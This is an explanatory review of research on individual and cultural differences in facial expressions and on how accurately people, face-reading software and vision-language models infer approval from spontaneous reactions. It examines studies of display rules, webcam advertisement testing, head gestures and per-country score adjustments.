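Differences between observers add to the differences between the people they observe. In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues (2022) asked 336 people to create faces expressing happiness, sadness, anger and fear. In each round, participants saw ten computer-generated faces and picked those that best matched the emotion. The software combined and randomly altered the chosen faces to produce the next ten. After the 11th round, each participant selected a final face.

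People's choices differed substantially. In 94% of comparisons between two people's final faces for the same emotion, the faces differed by more than randomness in the method would produce on average. The strength of individual facial features typically varied between people by 17% (for happiness) to 21% (for anger) of the full range of movement. Faces for the same emotion were still partly alike, particularly for happiness. When software sorted the final faces into four clusters, the share of each emotion's faces that it grouped together was 97% for happiness and 82% for anger, but only 63% for fear and 58% for sadness.

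*Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, an experiment with an earlier version of the method, found the same contrast among 105 people, who largely agreed on happy faces but varied widely on fearful and sad ones. Participants made similar choices when retested, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the variation.

People chose these faces rather than making them, so the faces show what a person expects an emotion to look like. Someone who chooses wide eyes and a stretched mouth for fear may sit motionless through a frightening film. Similarly, the high agreement on happy faces does not mean that people smile whenever they are pleased. To learn how chosen faces relate to spontaneous ones, researchers would have to film the same people during emotional events and compare the two.

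The method is more informative about how people read faces. In a follow-up, 35 participants named the emotions in faces that other people had created. They did significantly worse than expected only on the faces that differed most from their own choices. Developers who pay people to label viewers' reactions could therefore get inconsistent labels even for a viewer who always frowns the same way, partly because the labellers have different ideas of what anger looks like.

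### Sex and age

A 2003 meta-analysis by Marianne LaFrance and colleagues found that women smile more than men, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If smiling follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen woman smiles more than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, sex accounts for about 4% of the variation in smiling, so adjusting a program for sex would remove very little of the difference between individuals.

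Sex may also affect whether smiling or frowning is more informative. Reisenzein and colleagues report results from a 1993 experiment in which people rated the pleasantness of pictures while electrodes recorded their muscle activity. The average within-person correlation between pleasantness and smile-muscle activity was .36 in women and .04 in men. For unpleasantness and frowning-muscle activity, it was .29 in women and .40 in men. Assuming a bell curve, the smile muscle would be more active for the more pleasant of two pictures about 62% of the time in women and 51% in men, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

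An average correlation of .04 could mean that hardly any of the men's smile muscles responded to how pleasant the pictures were. It could also come from averaging two groups with opposite responses, men who smiled at pleasant pictures and men who smiled or grimaced at unpleasant ones. In that case, a program that knew each man's group might read many of the men quite well, despite the low average.

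Age could affect the timing of reactions as well as their range. After unpleasant pictures, the frowning muscle took longer to recover in older women than in younger women or in men. If a frown outlasts the event that caused it, a program could also read it as disapproval of the agent's next move. This one difference does not justify a general correction for age.

### Medical conditions and autism

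Parkinson's disease can reduce spontaneous facial movement, a symptom called facial masking, without a matching loss of feeling. It narrows the range, one of the four differences. A program fitted to other people would tend to classify someone with facial masking as indifferent, and a human carer could make the same mistake.

Facial palsy weakens or paralyses facial muscles, usually on one side, so its effect on automated smile detection depends on what the program measures. Schmidt and colleagues tracked only the right lip corner, because the electrodes were on the left side of the viewers' faces. This suited their participants, but the same method would miss a smile from someone whose right side was paralysed. After a palsy, nerves sometimes regrow to the wrong muscles, so that the eye narrows whenever the person smiles, and a program could then misclassify every smile as a Duchenne smile.

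A 2018 meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that autistic people made facial expressions less often and for shorter periods than other people, but not less intensely. Observers also judged their expressions less accurate. This could be because autistic people express feelings with different facial movements, because the observers were unfamiliar with them, or both. Kavanagh and colleagues note a suggestion that some social difficulties associated with autism arise because other people find autistic people harder to read. They add that the research behind this suggestion relied on subjective ratings of how expressive people were, so the role of facial movement itself is unclear.

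Depression and schizophrenia often reduce expressivity as well, but a psychiatric history poorly predicts how a person smiles. In the comedy experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, six viewers had a history of depression or anxiety and eight were siblings of people with such a history. None had significant symptoms on the day. Their smiles did not differ significantly in size or timing from those of the other 35 viewers, and dampened smiles were about equally common in people with and without a personal or family history (15% and 14%). With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

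## How cultures differ in showing and reading approval

A face-reading program that works on American viewers can fail on Japanese viewers for two reasons. Japanese viewers may show approval differently, or they may make similar expressions that the program misreads. Researchers study the first possibility by measuring facial expressions in several countries, and the second by showing the same expressions to people from different places and comparing how they read them.

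### What people think they should show

In *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), the psychologist David Matsumoto and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about display rules. Respondents said what a person should do when feeling each of seven emotions, such as happiness, anger or contempt, in various private and public situations. Across the countries, people favoured some restraint and thought it more acceptable to show feelings to members of their own group than to outsiders. Respondents in more individualist countries, where people depend less on group ties, favoured more expression overall, especially of positive emotions.

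The rules for showing emotion also depend on who is watching. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules* describes a 1990 comparison by Matsumoto in which Americans found showing negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese participants found it more appropriate towards outsiders and people of lower status. It is hard to guess which rule people would apply to a shop robot, which is an outsider and arguably has lower status.

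A survey like this measures what people consider proper. Someone who believes in restraint may still burst out laughing, so researchers also need to film people's reactions.

### Filming people as they watch advertisements

In 2017 Daniel McDuff, Jeffrey Girard and Rana el Kaliouby published a study of 740,984 people in 12 countries. Webcams filmed them watching television advertisements, either at home or in a market research facility, and software measured smiling and brow lowering. According to Girard and McDuff's *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*, people from more individualist countries lowered their brows more overall. They also smiled more than people from less individualist countries in the facilities, but smiled less at home. If developers used facility recordings to adjust smile measurements for country, the adjustment could therefore be in the wrong direction for people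 at home.

Girard and McDuff then extended the work to 866,726 people in 31 countries, using only recordings from facilities. Each person watched between one and ten advertisements. The researchers took the advertisement during which each person smiled for the largest share of the time, and averaged these shares by country. The last column below shows how many countries have contributed to each country's present population since 1500.

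| Country | Participants | Time spent smiling | Source countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 897 | 12.5% | 83 |
| Egypt | 13,018 | 10.9% | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 484 | 9.3% | 25 |
| El Salvador | 3,545 | 8.5% | 2 |
| China | 135,111 | 3.4% | 1 |
| Japan | 6,874 | 2.8% | 1 |
| Indonesia | 82,118 | 1.7% | 2 |

Americans smiled for more than seven times as long as Indonesians. Some of that gap may come from the advertisements rather than from differences in expressivity. Each country's participants saw advertisements from their own television, which avoided problems with language and unfamiliar references, but American advertisements may be funnier. People who watched ten advertisements also had more chances to reach a high maximum than people who watched one. The comparison did not include ratings of the advertisements, so it cannot show whether a Japanese viewer who smiled briefly liked an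 advertisement less than an American who smiled throughout.

### Countries with a history of migration

*Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity* (Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2015) proposes that some of these differences come from migration history. On this account, settlers from many places could not rely on a shared language or customs, so it helped to show feelings clearly, while people can infer more from the situation where nearly everyone descends from the same population. The paper reanalyses the display-rule survey and finds that people in countries with more source populations favoured more open expression (*r* = .50 across the 32 countries).

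Girard and McDuff found a similar relationship with filmed smiles (*r* = .56). After they controlled for five other characteristics, including individualism and wealth, doubling the number of source countries was associated with people smiling for about one percentage point more of an advertisement's length.

Migration is difficult to separate from geography in these data. Of the 11 countries in the sample with at least 20 source countries, ten are in the Americas and the other is the United Kingdom. El Salvador has only two source countries, yet people there smiled more than people in eight of the other ten countries in the Americas. Latin American countries share languages, religion and much of their television, and any of these might also affect how much people smile. The very large number of participants does not help, because a comparison between countries has only 31 data points.

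Rychlowska and colleagues also asked 726 people in nine countries why people in their culture smile. The respondents rated 15 possible causes, which fell into three groups: pleasure, forming bonds and managing status, which included feeling superior to the other person. In countries with fewer source populations, respondents gave more weight to status as a cause of smiling (*r* = −.82).

This matters because a smile of superiority at a clumsy robot is close to disapproval. But with only nine countries, a conventional 95% interval for the size of that correlation runs from about .34 to .96. The ratings also concern beliefs about smiles, so they don't show how often Indonesian users actually smile out of superiority.

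### Similar faces at weddings and football matches

Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, looked for similarities between cultures in videos that people had made for other purposes. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes the method. English speakers in India labelled 186,744 short YouTube clips with terms such as "amusement", "doubt" and "triumph", and the researchers trained a neural network to predict those labels from faces. They then applied the network to six million other videos from 144 countries. Separate networks identified the situation in each video, from its images for half of the videos and from its title and description for the other half.

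Expressions were associated with situations in similar ways across 12 world regions. For example, "amusement" was common with practical jokes and "pain" with weightlifting. On average, each region resembled the worldwide pattern, often more closely than it resembled any neighbouring region.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that a network trained on such labels can absorb the labellers' beliefs. The labellers all came from one country and had to choose from a list of emotion words such as "anger", instead of describing movements with words such as "scowl".

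The main finding holds despite her objection. If the network's label for a facial pattern had been "X" instead of "triumph", the pattern would still have appeared at sporting events around the world. But the labels limit what the method can find. The network would have no category for an expression that Indian English speakers do not recognize or have no word for, even though it could be common in Peru. The selection of clips also limits what the method can find. According to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021), raters searched for the training videos by hand, so viewers who barely moved when they showed their feelings were unlikely to be well represented.

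The method also cannot show what anyone felt. Alan Cowen, the first author, told Scientific American that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. The results suggest that expressions of triumph are not unique to one region, but they do not establish how much someone making such an expression in a given country likes what they are watching.

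### The same videos in Japan and the West

A later experiment filled some of these gaps by showing the same videos in different countries and asking viewers what they felt. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, including births, accidents, practical jokes and decaying animals. Most viewers were in North America, Europe or Japan.

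The researchers described each recording with 102 measures of expression, based on labels from people in the United States and from a neural network. They trained simple statistical models to use viewers' faces to predict the feelings a video aroused. The table shows how well a model trained on viewers from one country worked for viewers from the other. The correlations are estimates for reactions averaged over many viewers. The last column gives the results after the researchers adjusted each measure for its average and spread within each country.

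| Training data | Test data | Correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | USA | .70 | – |
| Japan | USA | .54 | .61 |
| Japan | Japan | .80 | – |
| USA | Japan | .01 | .67 |

Without the adjustment, the American model was useless in Japan. A model trained on Japanese faces predicted Japanese viewers' feelings very well, so the faces did carry the information. But some expressions differed between the cultures much more than others, whereas a uniform proportional weakening in Japan would have left the correlation largely intact. Amusement, joy, disgust and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe, while the few expressions that were stronger in Japan were at most 15% stronger. Amusement, joy and disgust are among the expressions that a program designed to detect approval would rely on most.

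The adjustment recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the two countries seem to differ mainly in how strongly people show each feeling. The facial movements linked to each feeling were also similar, with the Japanese pattern correlating at .84 with the American one. There were exceptions, such as interest, which Japanese viewers showed more strongly around both the eyes and the mouth. The adjustment made almost no difference among the United States, Canada and the European countries, so a developer who tested a program only there would have missed the problem.

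The Japanese sample had only 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each, so a few people with unusually still or expressive faces could have affected the results. The researchers also told everyone to react expressively, because people in a pilot study reported holding back. That instruction makes the recordings less like passive feedback, and Japanese and American viewers may have followed it to different degrees.

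Individual recordings were far less informative than averages. One person's reaction correlated with the average feeling that a video aroused at .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. An advertiser can average over hundreds of faces to learn whether a video amused viewers in Japan, but a household robot usually has only one or two.

### Readers from elsewhere

In a 2002 meta-analysis, the psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognized emotions from other cultures at rates above chance, but were about 9 percentage points more accurate with expressions from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

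Most of the research asked people to name the emotion in a posed expression, so the 9 points do not translate directly into errors about approval. Someone who mistakes disgust for anger would still conclude, correctly, that the person disliked something. Matsumoto also argued that a fair test needs equally clear expressions from every group, because otherwise a difference in the faces could be mistaken for a difference between the people reading them. This is hard to settle because, if Elfenbein and Ambady are right that groups have something like dialects of expression, making all the faces equivalent could remove the differences that give in-group readers their advantage.

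Readers across cultures also seem to recognize expressions more accurately in people from countries with diverse ancestry, according to earlier evidence summarized in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*. If so, a developer who tests a program in the United States, where ancestry is diverse, is testing it on faces that are relatively easy to read.

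In a 2012 experiment, Rachael Jack and colleagues studied how people expect emotions to look on a face. Fifteen Western and 15 East Asian observers each watched thousands of computer-animated faces with randomly combined movements. When a face looked meaningful to them, observers chose which of six emotions it showed and rated the emotion's intensity. From these choices, the researchers worked out which movements each observer associated with each emotion.

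Western observers expected a fairly distinct set of facial movements for each emotion. East Asian observers expected sets that overlapped more, particularly for surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and relied more on early movements around the eyes to judge intensity. For someone trying to read approval, confusing surprise with disgust is more serious than confusing disgust with anger, because surprise can be pleasant. The sample was small, at 30 people, and the expressions they expected may differ from spontaneous ones.

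A much larger study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found more agreement. In it, 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela photographed themselves imitating faces from a set of 4,659 images, and rated what each face conveyed using 48 terms for emotions and mental states. A neural network then learned to predict each country's ratings from the imitations. Because many different people had imitated each face, the network could not rely on the age, sex or ethnicity of the person in the original picture.

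The researchers identified 28 patterns of facial movement with a consistent meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them had very similar meanings in all six. These included patterns for satisfaction, boredom and disappointment, though the evidence for disappointment was not statistically significant in Ethiopia. The least similar patterns could badly mislead an observer. For example, people in three countries read one pattern as determination, while people elsewhere read it as anger or joy. The countries shared 63% of the variation in meaning. The other 37% is an upper limit on cultural differences, because it also includes the effects of imperfect translation and sampling error.

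Brooks and colleagues handled labels better than Cowen and Keltner did, because participants in each country gave their own ratings, in Chinese, Amharic, Spanish or English. But people can agree about what a face conveys and still be wrong, as they would be if participants in all six countries mistook a polite smile for satisfaction.

Even a cue that seems purely physical can depend on culture. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* describes research in which Canadians typically raised their cheeks when they posed a smile, but Gabonese participants did not. Participants from mainland China paid attention to this cue only when judging French-Canadian smiles. A program that filtered out smiles without raised cheeks as merely polite would therefore let many posed Canadian smiles through but remove more of the posed Gabonese ones.

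### Nods and shakes

Head movements can differ more sharply between cultures, because a nod for "yes" is a convention. In Bulgaria, many people move their heads from side to side for "yes" and up and down for "no". In Greece and Turkey, people often say "no" by tipping the head back once, sometimes with raised eyebrows. A program that treats any vertical head movement as a nod could record that refusal as consent. In much of India, people tilt the head from side to side to agree, acknowledge a speaker or show goodwill, and someone unfamiliar with the gesture may mistake it for a head shake or hesitation.

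Someone who knows that a country reverses the signs for yes and no can still misread them. The linguist Roman Jakobson recounted that Russian soldiers in Bulgaria during the war of 1877–78 found the local signs to be the reverse of their own. The soldiers could adopt the Bulgarian signs without much effort, but then the Bulgarians could not tell whether a particular Russian was using the Russian code or the Bulgarian one.

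A robot in Sofia would face the same uncertainty with tourists, and with Bulgarians used to dealing with foreigners. Suppose 70% of its users nod for "no" and 30% nod for "yes". If the robot took a nod to mean "yes", it would misread 70% of users, and switching the meanings would make it misread the other 30% every time they answered.

Countries where a nod means "yes" can still differ in how often listeners nod to show they are following. In Japan, these nods accompany short responses called *aizuchi*, such as "*hai*" or "*un*". The linguist Senko Maynard compared casual conversations in Japan and the United States and found that Japanese speakers nodded much more often than Americans.

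A program trained on how often people nod in American conversations could wrongly classify a Japanese user's ordinary polite nodding as enthusiasm. If developers then adjusted it to Japanese habits, it could wrongly classify an American nodding at a typical American rate as disliking an explanation.

### Programs trained mostly on one population

Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, found that face databases from different countries differ in the facial movements they contain. Some of these differences may come from how the photographers instructed their models, but a program trained on one database will learn that database's movements whatever their cause.

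A program can also misread people who show the expressions it was trained to recognize. Nazanin Andalibi, who studies technology at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some algorithms keep associating Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiles. Adjusting for how much different groups smile would not correct this error, because the program is misinterpreting the expressions it detects. To find the error, developers have to compare how the program reads people from different groups who make the same movements.

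For differences in showing, the adjustment by Cowen and colleagues looks like an easy remedy. It subtracts the country's average from a measurement and divides the result by the country's standard deviation:

adjusted smile = (measured smile − country average) ÷ country standard deviation

In a hypothetical expressive country, smiles average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In a more reserved country, they average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured in standard deviations from the country's average, a smile of 0.8 in the first country becomes +0.5, and a smile of 0.4 in the second becomes +2. The smaller smile is more unusual for its country, so the program treats it as the stronger sign of pleasure.

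This works well for averages over many people, but it can make an individual's reading worse. Suppose one viewer in the reserved country has a cheerful resting face that measures 0.5 when she feels nothing in particular. The adjustment turns this into +3, so the program rates her as delighted by everything. The expressive country's figures would have given her a score of −0.25, which is much closer to the truth. The correction for her country misreads her because it is based on what is typical there, and her resting face is more cheerful than that.

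Such viewers are probably not rare. When Cowen and colleagues used people's facial expressions to explain differences in what they reported feeling, 70% of what the expressions explained was specific to the individual. Much less was specific to the country (6% or 11%; both figures appear in the paper). Country is also a crude stand-in for culture. Maricopa Community Colleges cites a 1993 study in which Matsumoto found that display rules differed among ethnic groups within the United States, and people who move abroad don't immediately change how they express themselves.

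A national average can still be a reasonable starting point when a system has no other information about someone, provided that the average comes from a similar setting and is given little weight. If the system still relies on it after collecting weeks of data on each user, two people who smile identically at the same joke will keep getting different scores because they live in different countries.

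## How accurately people and machines read approval from reactions

Students do only slightly better than chance at reading mild reactions on the faces of other students at their university. The best evidence comes from two hidden-camera experiments. These resembled passive feedback because the people filmed did not know that anyone would read their faces.

### Guessing preferences from a few seconds of film

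North, Todorov and Osherson (2010), in *Inferring the preferences of others from spontaneous, low-emotional facial expressions*, secretly filmed eight people as they looked at pairs of pictures. After each pair, the person being filmed said which person was more attractive, which cartoon was funnier, which animal was cuter or which painting was better. Another 56 people watched the clips without seeing the pictures and guessed the choices. Masip, North and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Prediction of Preferences Using Facial Expressions*, report that these guesses were right 68% of the time for cartoons but only 55% or 56% of the time for people, animals and paintings, compared with 50% by chance.

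Cartoons may have been easier because amusement shows on the face more than other pleasant feelings do. But the cartoon clips also lasted seven seconds, while the others lasted only three, so the guessers had more information.

The guessers rated how expressive each filmed person was, and these ratings did not predict whose preferences they guessed best. This fits the distinction between expressivity and readability, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight people on film, a correlation would have to reach about .7 to be statistically significant. Zaki and colleagues, who had more data, found a weak positive link between the two.

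In a second experiment, North, Todorov and Osherson (2012), in *Accuracy of Inferring Self- and Other-Preferences from Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, filmed 28 students as they each looked at 72 images for three seconds each. After each image, the students used a finer scale, from −10 to 10, to rate how attractive a pictured person was, how much they would like a painting on their wall, or how cute an animal was. Most students used nearly the whole scale, so there were real differences in opinion to detect.

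At least a month later, 26 of the students came back and watched silent clips of themselves and three others. They guessed the rating that went with each clip, again without seeing the images. The table shows the average correlation between guesses and ratings.

| Images | Guessing another person's ratings | Guessing one's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | .14 | .15 |
| Animals | .21 | .24 |
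| People | .06 | .21 |
| All three | .14 | .19 |

The guesses were better than chance overall, though the .06 for other students' ratings of people could easily be zero. Students were not reliably better at reading themselves than at reading others. One explanation is that three seconds of a calm face contain little information about preference. Another is that people seldom see their own faces and have little practice reading them.

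### What the figure of 57% means

North and colleagues convert the correlation of .14 into an accuracy of 57%. Nobody counted 57 correct guesses in every 100. The figure comes from a convention for displaying correlations, called the Binomial Effect Size Display:

displayed accuracy = 50% + (*r* ÷ 2)

The convention describes a case in which viewers like half of the images and guessers answer "liked" half of the time. In that case, a correlation of .14 means that guessers answer "liked" for 57% of the liked images and 43% of the disliked ones. The students guessed on a 21-point scale, so these percentages do not describe their actual answers.

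A correlation of *r* = .14 means that a guesser would put two randomly chosen images in the right order about 54% of the time, under the same bell-curve assumption used earlier. For the students' guesses about themselves (*r* = .19), the figure is about 56%. These percentages are also converted from correlations, but they describe a task that a face-reading system might have, such as deciding which of two moves a viewer liked more.

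### Simple measures of facial movement

Masip and colleagues tested whether software could guess preferences as accurately as people had in the 2010 experiment. They could use only 235 of the 384 pairs of clips. In many of the others, a hand or another object hid part of the face, and one viewer chewed gum throughout.

Their two algorithms measured how much the face moved, regardless of the type of expression. Software located 66 landmarks in each frame and calculated their average distance from the centre of the face, which changes when, for example, the mouth opens. One algorithm took the standard deviation of this distance over the middle third of the clip, and the other took the difference between its largest and smallest values. Each algorithm picked the clip in a pair with more movement as the reaction to the preferred picture. The researchers also trained a program to weigh the movement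 of each landmark separately.

| Reader | People | Cartoons | Paintings | Animals | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 52% | 66% | 56% | 59% | 58% |
| Standard deviation | 62% | 61% | 56% | 54% | 59% |
| Largest minus smallest | 59% | 67% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Trained program | 59% | 65% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

The simple algorithms' overall scores, which seem to match those of the human judges, depend on a decision the researchers made after looking at the data. Viewers' faces moved more in response to the less attractive person and the less cute animal, so the researchers reversed the rule for those two categories. If they had kept the original rule throughout, the first algorithm would have scored about 50% and the second about 51%.

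Choosing the direction afterwards also raises the score expected from guessing. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair in those two categories, then reversed all the answers in a category if most were wrong, would average about 55% in each.

The trained program avoids this problem because it learned the direction from the training clips. Its 58% score suggests that facial movement contains some information about preference. However, the researchers held out pairs of clips, not people, so the program was tested on people it had already seen in training. The most convincing result is for cartoons, where the algorithms did well without a reversed rule.

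### Adding webcam reactions to survey answers

Designers of a system that can ask its users questions need to know what the users' faces add to the answers. In the Space Invaders experiment with a software co-player, Candon and colleagues predicted players' preferences with and without their webcam reactions. Players answered survey questions after each game, including whether they had liked the co-player's behaviour. The researchers tested each model on a new player.

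With survey answers alone, the best F1 scores for the four learning methods ranged from .50 to .52. Guessing at random in proportion to how often players gave each answer would have scored .33. When the researchers added facial and head movements, the best scores rose to between .54 and .56 for three methods but fell for the fourth, *k*-nearest neighbours.

Each of these scores is the best of many attempts. The researchers describe four ways of preparing the survey answers and 20 ways of preparing the nonverbal measurements. If they tried every combination, each score with reactions is the best of 80, and each score without them is the best of 4. Picking the best of 80 leaves more room for luck, so the true improvement from adding reactions may be smaller than it looks. However, the researchers chose each method's settings using only survey data, which could have put the models with reactions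 at a disadvantage.

In a random forest model that also used demographic and game data, the three most useful inputs were survey answers about how much players liked the co-player, how annoying they found it and how competent it seemed. The two most useful nonverbal inputs mainly reflected blinking, raised outer brows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips. Smiling was not prominent in either, so a system that looked only for smiles could have missed most of what facial data added to the predictions.

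The researchers excluded 166 of their 360 recruits. Some asked to withdraw or had poor internet connections, while others had too little usable webcam data. The scores therefore come only from people whom the system could record properly. An ordinary product would also have users like those who were excluded, and it would have to rely on what they said or did.

### Predicting who liked an advertisement

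Approval should be much easier to read from reactions to funny advertisements than to paintings, since people watch the advertisements for longer and are meant to laugh at them. In *Automatic measurement of ad preferences from facial responses gathered over the Internet*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2014) recorded people through their own webcams as they watched three Super Bowl advertisements, for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen. Afterwards, viewers could say that they loved the advertisement, that it was all right or that it was not their thing.

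The software divided each recording into 20 equal parts and noted the strongest smile in each, so that the program could use the timing of smiles as well as their strength. Smiles in the last quarter were most closely related to liking. People may give more weight to the end of an experience when they rate it, but the most obvious jokes in these advertisements also came in the last quarter.

The researchers trained the program on two advertisements and tested it on the third. It reached an AUC of .82, compared with .50 for guessing. The table shows its individual predictions.

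| | Viewer liked the advertisement | Viewer disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicted liking | 1,078 | 56 |
| Program predicted disliking | 236 | 142 |

The program was right 81% of the time, but predicting that everyone liked the advertisement would have been right 87% of the time. Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as in the earlier example of the frowning viewer. The program found 72% of the viewers who disliked the advertisement, while predicting that everyone liked it would have found none of them. But 62% of the program's predictions of dislike were wrong, because so many more viewers liked the advertisements.

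Several features of the study made the task easier than reading an ordinary viewer's reactions. The researchers left out everyone who gave the neutral answer, so the program never had to recognize indifference. Viewers could skip questions, and only about half answered each one. The researchers also discarded about a third of the recordings because the software tracked the face in fewer than 90% of the frames.

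Many errors involved viewers who showed little expression, including some who said they loved the advertisement but hardly smiled. Other errors involved viewers who smiled at someone watching with them. A better smile detector raised accuracy from 76% to 81%, mainly because it detected faint smiles and worked better in poor lighting.

Other research on advertisements also suggests that humour matters. *Face reading technology* (Karapanagiotis, Krause and Krick, 2026) reviews a 2014 study in which facial happiness predicted people's attitudes to moderately and very amusing advertisements, but not to less amusing ones. In a 1995 study, hand-coded expressions added nothing to viewers' own reports of their feelings.

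Karapanagiotis and colleagues also ran their own experiment on whether faces help predict people's choices. Participants saw advertisements for six kinds of confectionery, either as videos of 15 to 20 seconds or as posters shown for three seconds each, while a camera recorded their faces. They then answered questions about the advertisements and products, and chose between every pair of products. The analysis covered 95 people.

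In the simplest model, the survey answers alone predicted 79% of the choices. Adding facial measurements raised this to about 82% for people who had watched videos but left it at 79% for people who had seen posters. Replacing the facial measurements with participants' own reports of their emotions gave about the same accuracy for videos. In more flexible models, facial measurements predicted choices three to five percentage points better than reported emotions did for videos, with a smaller advantage for posters.

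The three-point gain for videos is hard to interpret because the 79% baseline covers all participants, while the 82% covers only those who saw videos. The video group's choices may simply have been easier to predict. The survey also asked whether people liked each product and intended to buy it, so their facial reactions could add little to the prediction.

Research on films and other video has found similar differences between viewers. McDuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Joho and colleagues that used facial activity to predict which parts of a clip each viewer would consider a highlight. The method worked to some extent, but individual reactions varied considerably.

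### An audience's average and one viewer

A simple formula shows how much averaging over an audience helps. If each viewer's reaction has a correlation of *r* with the audience's overall liking, and the viewers' errors are independent, the average reaction of *n* viewers has a correlation of

*r*√*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²).

If *r* is .14, the average of 10 viewers correlates at .41 with the audience's liking, and the average of 100 viewers at .82. Averaging largely cancels out errors such as one person smiling at a text message and another frowning at the sun.

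Averaging viewers' reactions does not remove errors that the viewers share. If everyone laughs when the bus crashes, averaging a thousand faces gives a more precise result, but it is still misleading. This may be one reason why even the averaged reactions of American viewers reached a correlation of only about .70 in the webcam experiment by Cowen and colleagues.

A program can often predict viewers' average emotional ratings of a picture from the picture alone. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared viewers' average ratings with predictions from five vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. On one set of pictures, the mean correlation across the models was .93 for joy, .91 for disgust and .76 for amusement. A program that reads viewers' faces is therefore useful for predicting an audience's average only if it is more accurate than a program that uses only the picture.

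This could also affect the AUC of .82 for the Super Bowl advertisements. Among viewers who gave a clear opinion, 95% liked Volkswagen's advertisement, compared with about 80% for each of the other two. If the researchers pooled the three advertisements before calculating the AUC, a program that could tell only whether someone was watching Volkswagen's would have scored about .67. To measure how well a program reads individuals, researchers need to compare people who watched the same thing.

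An average across people removes the information about individuals that a system serving one person needs. Even if nine in ten people enjoy a robot's jokes, its owner may not.

### Posed and spontaneous test faces

Many of the highest published scores for face-reading software come from posed photographs. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the commercial program FaceReader does very well on two collections of such photographs, for which its developers report accuracies of 97% and 99%. One of these collections shows 30 people chosen from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience, and includes only the photographs that judges found clearest and most intense.

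The researchers then tested FaceReader, several neural networks and several vision-language models on videos of actors speaking. Average performance fell from about 72% on the photographs to less than 30% on the harder videos, and on one collection FaceReader did worse than random guessing. The expressions in the videos were less intense, and speaking moves the mouth in ways that software can mistake for emotion. Spontaneity cannot explain the drop, because the videos were still acted.

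Kim and colleagues report that people typically recognize 15% to 65% of spontaneous expressions correctly, while software recognizes 50% to 70%. The ranges come from different experiments with different expressions and answer options, so they do not establish that software is better.

Of the 25 databases of spontaneous expressions that Kim and colleagues reviewed, only one lists liking among its emotions. A developer can therefore report good results on spontaneous disgust and fear without having tested the software on liking, the reaction that matters for feedback.

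It can also be hard to tell whether a collection contains posed or spontaneous faces. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) looked for posed images using clues such as plain backgrounds and recognizable actors. It also classified a smile as posed if the lips were parted but the cheeks were not raised, although the research on Duchenne smiles suggests this cue is unreliable.

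Cameras can pick up more than visible movement. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, recorded 110 students with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras as they watched short clips alone. From the first four seconds, a program correctly identified which of five types of clip a new person was watching in 44% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

The program did worst on amusing clips, at 34%, although amusement is usually the easiest feeling to see. It relied partly on blood flow and skin temperature, and a chin rest kept the students' heads still, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary webcam could do. The study also scored the program's answers against the type of clip rather than the student's feeling, and the students reported the intended emotion only 71% of the time.

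### Current multimodal models

Vision-language models can describe a face without special training, but several tend to identify happiness too often. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found this bias in every program they tested. It was especially strong in the vision-language models, whose F1 scores for fear and anger were often near zero. Many of these models were small, such as SmolVLM, so larger ones may do better.

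The Gemini models in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* made similar errors with gestures. The best model recognized 85% of positive gestures but only 59% of negative ones. People recognized 76% of the positive gestures and 77% of the negative ones. A model with this bias would record too much approval and miss many of the occasions when an agent annoyed someone.

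Poor scores can also result from how researchers obtain a model's answer. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. When a model lists the emotions it sees, one that narrowly misses the list counts the same as one that is clearly absent. Hallmen instead used the probability that the model gave to the answer "yes" for each emotion. This change raised models' scores from below to above the level of agreement among the experts.

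The result concerns agreement with observers, since a computer-generated portrait has no feelings to check. Agreeing with observers is easier than agreeing with the person being observed. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that models trained on observers' labels of speech and text were less accurate when tested against speakers' own reports.

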